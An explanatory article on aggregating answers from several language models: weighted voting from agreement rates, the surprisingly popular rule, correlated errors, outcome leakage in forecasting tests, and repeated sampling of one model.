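The number of options can change which answer wins. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and answers A, while two others, right 70% and 60% of the time, both answer B. With two options, the likelihood ratios are 9 for A and 7/3 × 1.5 = 3.5 for B, so A wins. With four, they are 27 for A and 7 × 4.5 = 31.5 for B, so B wins. Agreement counts for more when there are more possible wrong answers, as with the fleet of 100 vans. But shuffling doesn't make a wrong option less tempting, and if models that err usually choose the same one, the formula gives their agreement far too much weight.

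To estimate the accuracies without an answer key, Ai and colleagues count how often each pair of models agrees. Under their assumptions, models i and j agree with probability

xᵢxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ) / (K − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A computer searches for the accuracies that best fit all the observed agreement rates. With three models and two options, this is equivalent to the calculation for Cleo, Dan and Eve.

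Ai and colleagues exclude the mirror-image solution by assuming that every model does at least as well as a random guess. The ambiguity is less of a problem with four options, because two independent models that were always wrong would agree only a third of the time and so could not be mistaken for two accurate ones.

### Inverting the surprisingly popular rule

Ai and colleagues also tried the surprisingly popular rule, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than predicted. They calculated the predictions from all the recorded answers, for example from how often one model picks A when another does, rather than asking the models for them. They prove that, on average, this version of the rule gives the right answer a smaller lead than a simple majority vote does.

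The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the rules as weighted votes. Let r = (Kx − 1)/(K − 1) be a model's reliability, which is 0 for a random guesser and 1 for a model that is always right. Let r̄ be the average reliability of the other models. The formulas that Ai and colleagues use then give a model these weights:

| Rule | Weight of the model's vote |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Surprisingly popular | 1 − r × r̄ |
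| Inverse version | 1 + r × r̄ / (K − 1) |

An accurate model's vote predicts the other models' votes well, so it raises the predicted support for its own answer. The surprisingly popular rule subtracts this predicted support, so it gives the most accurate models the least weight. Ai and colleagues' inverse version instead subtracts the support that would have been predicted if each model had given a different answer, which gives accurate models more weight.

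In one example, two models are always right and two choose between two options by coin toss. The majority is right 7/8 of the time, because the vote ties whenever both coin-tossers are wrong, and ties are broken at random. The surprisingly popular rule picks the coin-tossers' answer in those ties, so it is right only 3/4 of the time, while the inverse version is always right.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the surprisingly popular rule does badly because language models have less systematic bias than human crowds. But the calculated predictions also lack the information that makes the rule work for people. In the Philadelphia example, respondents predict that many others will say yes to that particular question. Predictions based on models' general habits can't show that a question is misleading. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the rule would perform if an observer asked the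 models to predict each other's answers.

### What the weights gained

Ai and colleagues tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4) on three datasets. For UltraFeedback, the models chose the better of two replies to a prompt. For MMLU, they answered exam questions with four options. For the third dataset, from the Indian charity ARMMAN, they predicted whether a mother would listen to her next recorded health message. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right.

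| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Inverse version | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Weights estimated from agreement | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

Voting with the estimated weights scored 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher than majority voting. It scored about half a point higher than the best single model on two datasets, but lower than that model on MMLU.

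Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. With two options, the inverse version's weights lie between 1 and 2, so one model can't outvote the other three. The rule can therefore differ from a majority vote only when the models split two against two, and a majority vote then picks at random. Adding a fifth model would also prevent ties.

The gains were larger for groups that included weaker models. The largest was in an ARMMAN test, where the weights estimated from agreement raised accuracy from 70.1% to 84.3%. Four groups that included Phi-4 all scored exactly 84.3%, which suggests that the method was simply reproducing Phi-4's answers. Ai and colleagues also estimate the weights a second way, using the inverse version's answers as a provisional answer key. In the same test, this scored 68.5%, below the majority vote. The two estimates gave identical results for the four stronger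 models, but they can evidently differ widely when the models are weak.

When Ai and colleagues combined all eight of their models, including a weaker one from each family, the estimated weights still gave more accurate answers than the majority. But the answers were less accurate on every dataset than with the four stronger models alone. If the errors had been independent and the weights correct, the extra models could not have lowered the expected accuracy.

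### When the models are not independent

Models may all do well on easy questions and all do badly on hard ones. Ai and colleagues give an example with two models that are always right on 70% of questions and answer the rest by independent coin flips. Each model is right on 85% of questions, and both are right on 77.5%, rather than the 72% expected if their errors were independent.

They extend their theory to this case by giving each question an easiness α and each model an ability β. The probability that a model is right is then

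e^(αβ) / (K − 1 + e^(αβ))

The best weights are the abilities β, however hard the questions are. The inverse version also keeps its larger expected lead over the majority vote. But an observer who ignores difficulty when estimating the models' accuracy from their agreement will overestimate it. The two models in the example agree on 85% of questions, so the usual formula would give each an accuracy of 92%.

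The extension also assumes that every model does at least as well as chance on every question, so it allows for hard questions but not misleading ones. Ai and colleagues looked at 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four stronger models had chosen the same wrong answer. The majority was right on 17% of them, and using the estimated weights gave the right answer on 25%. Low scores are unsurprising because the researchers used the answer key to select questions that the models got wrong.

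### Forecasts and leaked outcomes

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published an early test of a model crowd, using the median forecast of 12 models on each of 31 questions from a live tournament. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes the model crowd's accuracy as statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, though, the test could have missed a substantial difference.

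Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The questions had already resolved, so the models' training text might have included the outcomes. To avoid this, Douven compared the methods on 94 "clean" questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' training cutoffs.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 clean questions |
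|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Linear pool | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The median and the linear pool were worse than answering 50% every time, and the logarithmic pool was worse still. The two learned methods did better, but they were supervised, since Douven had trained them on 160 earlier questions with known outcomes. Only the logistic regression beat answering 50%, and with 94 questions its small advantage could easily be due to chance.

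Douven attributes the improvement over simple averages to differences between the models' errors. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, and it tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the others'. But much of the improvement may come from less extreme forecasts. Douven found a formula that scored 0.243 using only the difference between the probabilities from Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. It always gives a forecast between 27% and 73%, and exactly 50% when the two models agree. Moving overconfident forecasts toward 50% can greatly improve their Brier score, even if the formula contains little information about the event.

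Leaked outcomes made some models look much better than they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of those that resolved later. On the original set of 208 questions, the linear pool of ten large commercial models scored 0.254, compared with 0.345 for five small models that Douven ran locally. On the clean questions, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, so most of the large models' advantage disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth.

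The market was much more accurate than the models. On the 208 questions, its final prices scored 0.098, compared with 0.266 for the linear pool of all 15 models. Traders could follow the news until each question closed, so Douven also scored the market's prices at the latest training cutoff, August 2025, and got 0.132, about half the models' score. But about three-quarters of the questions had already closed by then, so their prices reflected nearly all the news before the outcome.

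The comparison is fairer at an earlier date, September 2024, which was the training cutoff of three OpenAI models and when only 27 of the questions had closed. The market's prices then scored 0.204, while the three models scored between 0.328 and 0.347. The market therefore did clearly better even when most of the outcomes were still unknown. Douven points out that this doesn't contradict the 2024 study, because its human forecasters were volunteers who answered once, not traders who could keep reacting to news and to each other.

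### How to read a correlation between forecasting errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes had probably leaked. On the remaining 414 questions, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) were between 0.212 and 0.248, while the Metaculus community scored 0.100. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with noise.

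The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters give random probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the events, yet the errors have a correlation of 0.8:

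0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.8

The first 0.25 is the variance of the outcome, which both errors share, and 0.25² is the variance of each forecast. The correlation can therefore be high because the forecasters know little rather than because they make the same mistakes. Measuring it separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative.

Models could also make human forecasters' errors more correlated if many people consult the same models. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. Community forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but the community's general movement towards the truth would explain this shift. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence.

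### Asking one model thirty times

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to enlarge a crowd. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this approach in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that asked for rough estimates of quantities. They used logarithms, as in the study of Swiss students.

They divide each error into a shared part, the model's average error on that question, and a private part, the random variation between its answers. For the typical model, the average error on a question accounted for 90.6% of the variance in its errors. Putting this into the formula for the effective number of agents gives

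30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1

so thirty answers were worth about as much as one. They reduced the average error by 1.7% for the typical model and 5.4% at most. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

The thirty answers clustered around the wrong number without influencing each other. They were still independent in the sense that, once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on a question, one answer's deviation barely helped predict another's. Every model also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the variance in the question-level errors.

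Discussion did not correct these errors. After three rounds in which copies of a model saw each other's answers, the spread of their estimates fell by 93%, but the question-level error barely changed. Accuracy improved at least as much when each copy revised its answer alone.

Using different models helped more. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of five teams that each used copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. All the models were fairly small, and the researchers turned off any extended reasoning, so larger or reasoning models may behave differently.

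Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested larger models on eight estimation tasks. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 estimates each, and compared each model's average with the average of a pool of ten estimates from each model. The pool's average was 72% off for the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, while its individual estimates were off by 110% on average. Some of this benefit comes automatically from averaging.

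In this small test, pooling protected against a bad choice of model but didn't reliably beat a good one. The pool had the smallest error on three of the eight tasks, Gemini on another three, and Claude on the other two. But Gemini's average for the subway was 403% off. The pool was the worst of the four on only one task, where every method was within 1% of the truth.

### Whether to poll a crowd or pick one model

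The case for a crowd of models is therefore strongest when the observer can't tell which model is best. But models' results on other questions are often public, so she may have a good idea. Manrique and colleagues found that the ranking of models was largely stable across ten areas of law, so a model that did well in one area was usually a good choice in another. An observer who has such results should expect little from a simple vote, which costs more than using one good model and may be less accurate.

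A crowd of models is more useful if the observer examines their reasoning as well as their final answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps in the models' reasoning. Where two lines of reasoning diverge, another model judges which next step has better support. In tests with small models, this method was right about three percentage points more often than a majority vote. On a set of school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it found the right answer 65% of the time. The judging model can still share the majority's mistake, and Yang and colleagues trained it on problems with known answers to resist popular wrong ones.

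Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, also used known answers, in this case to train a program that chooses between the responses of three small models. The program bases its choice on how similar the responses are, how good the reasoning seems and which model wrote each one. It was right 4.6 percentage points more often than the best single model and 8.1 points more often than a majority vote. To use this method, an observer would first need a set of similar questions with known answers. Kallem used about 3,200 for training and validation.
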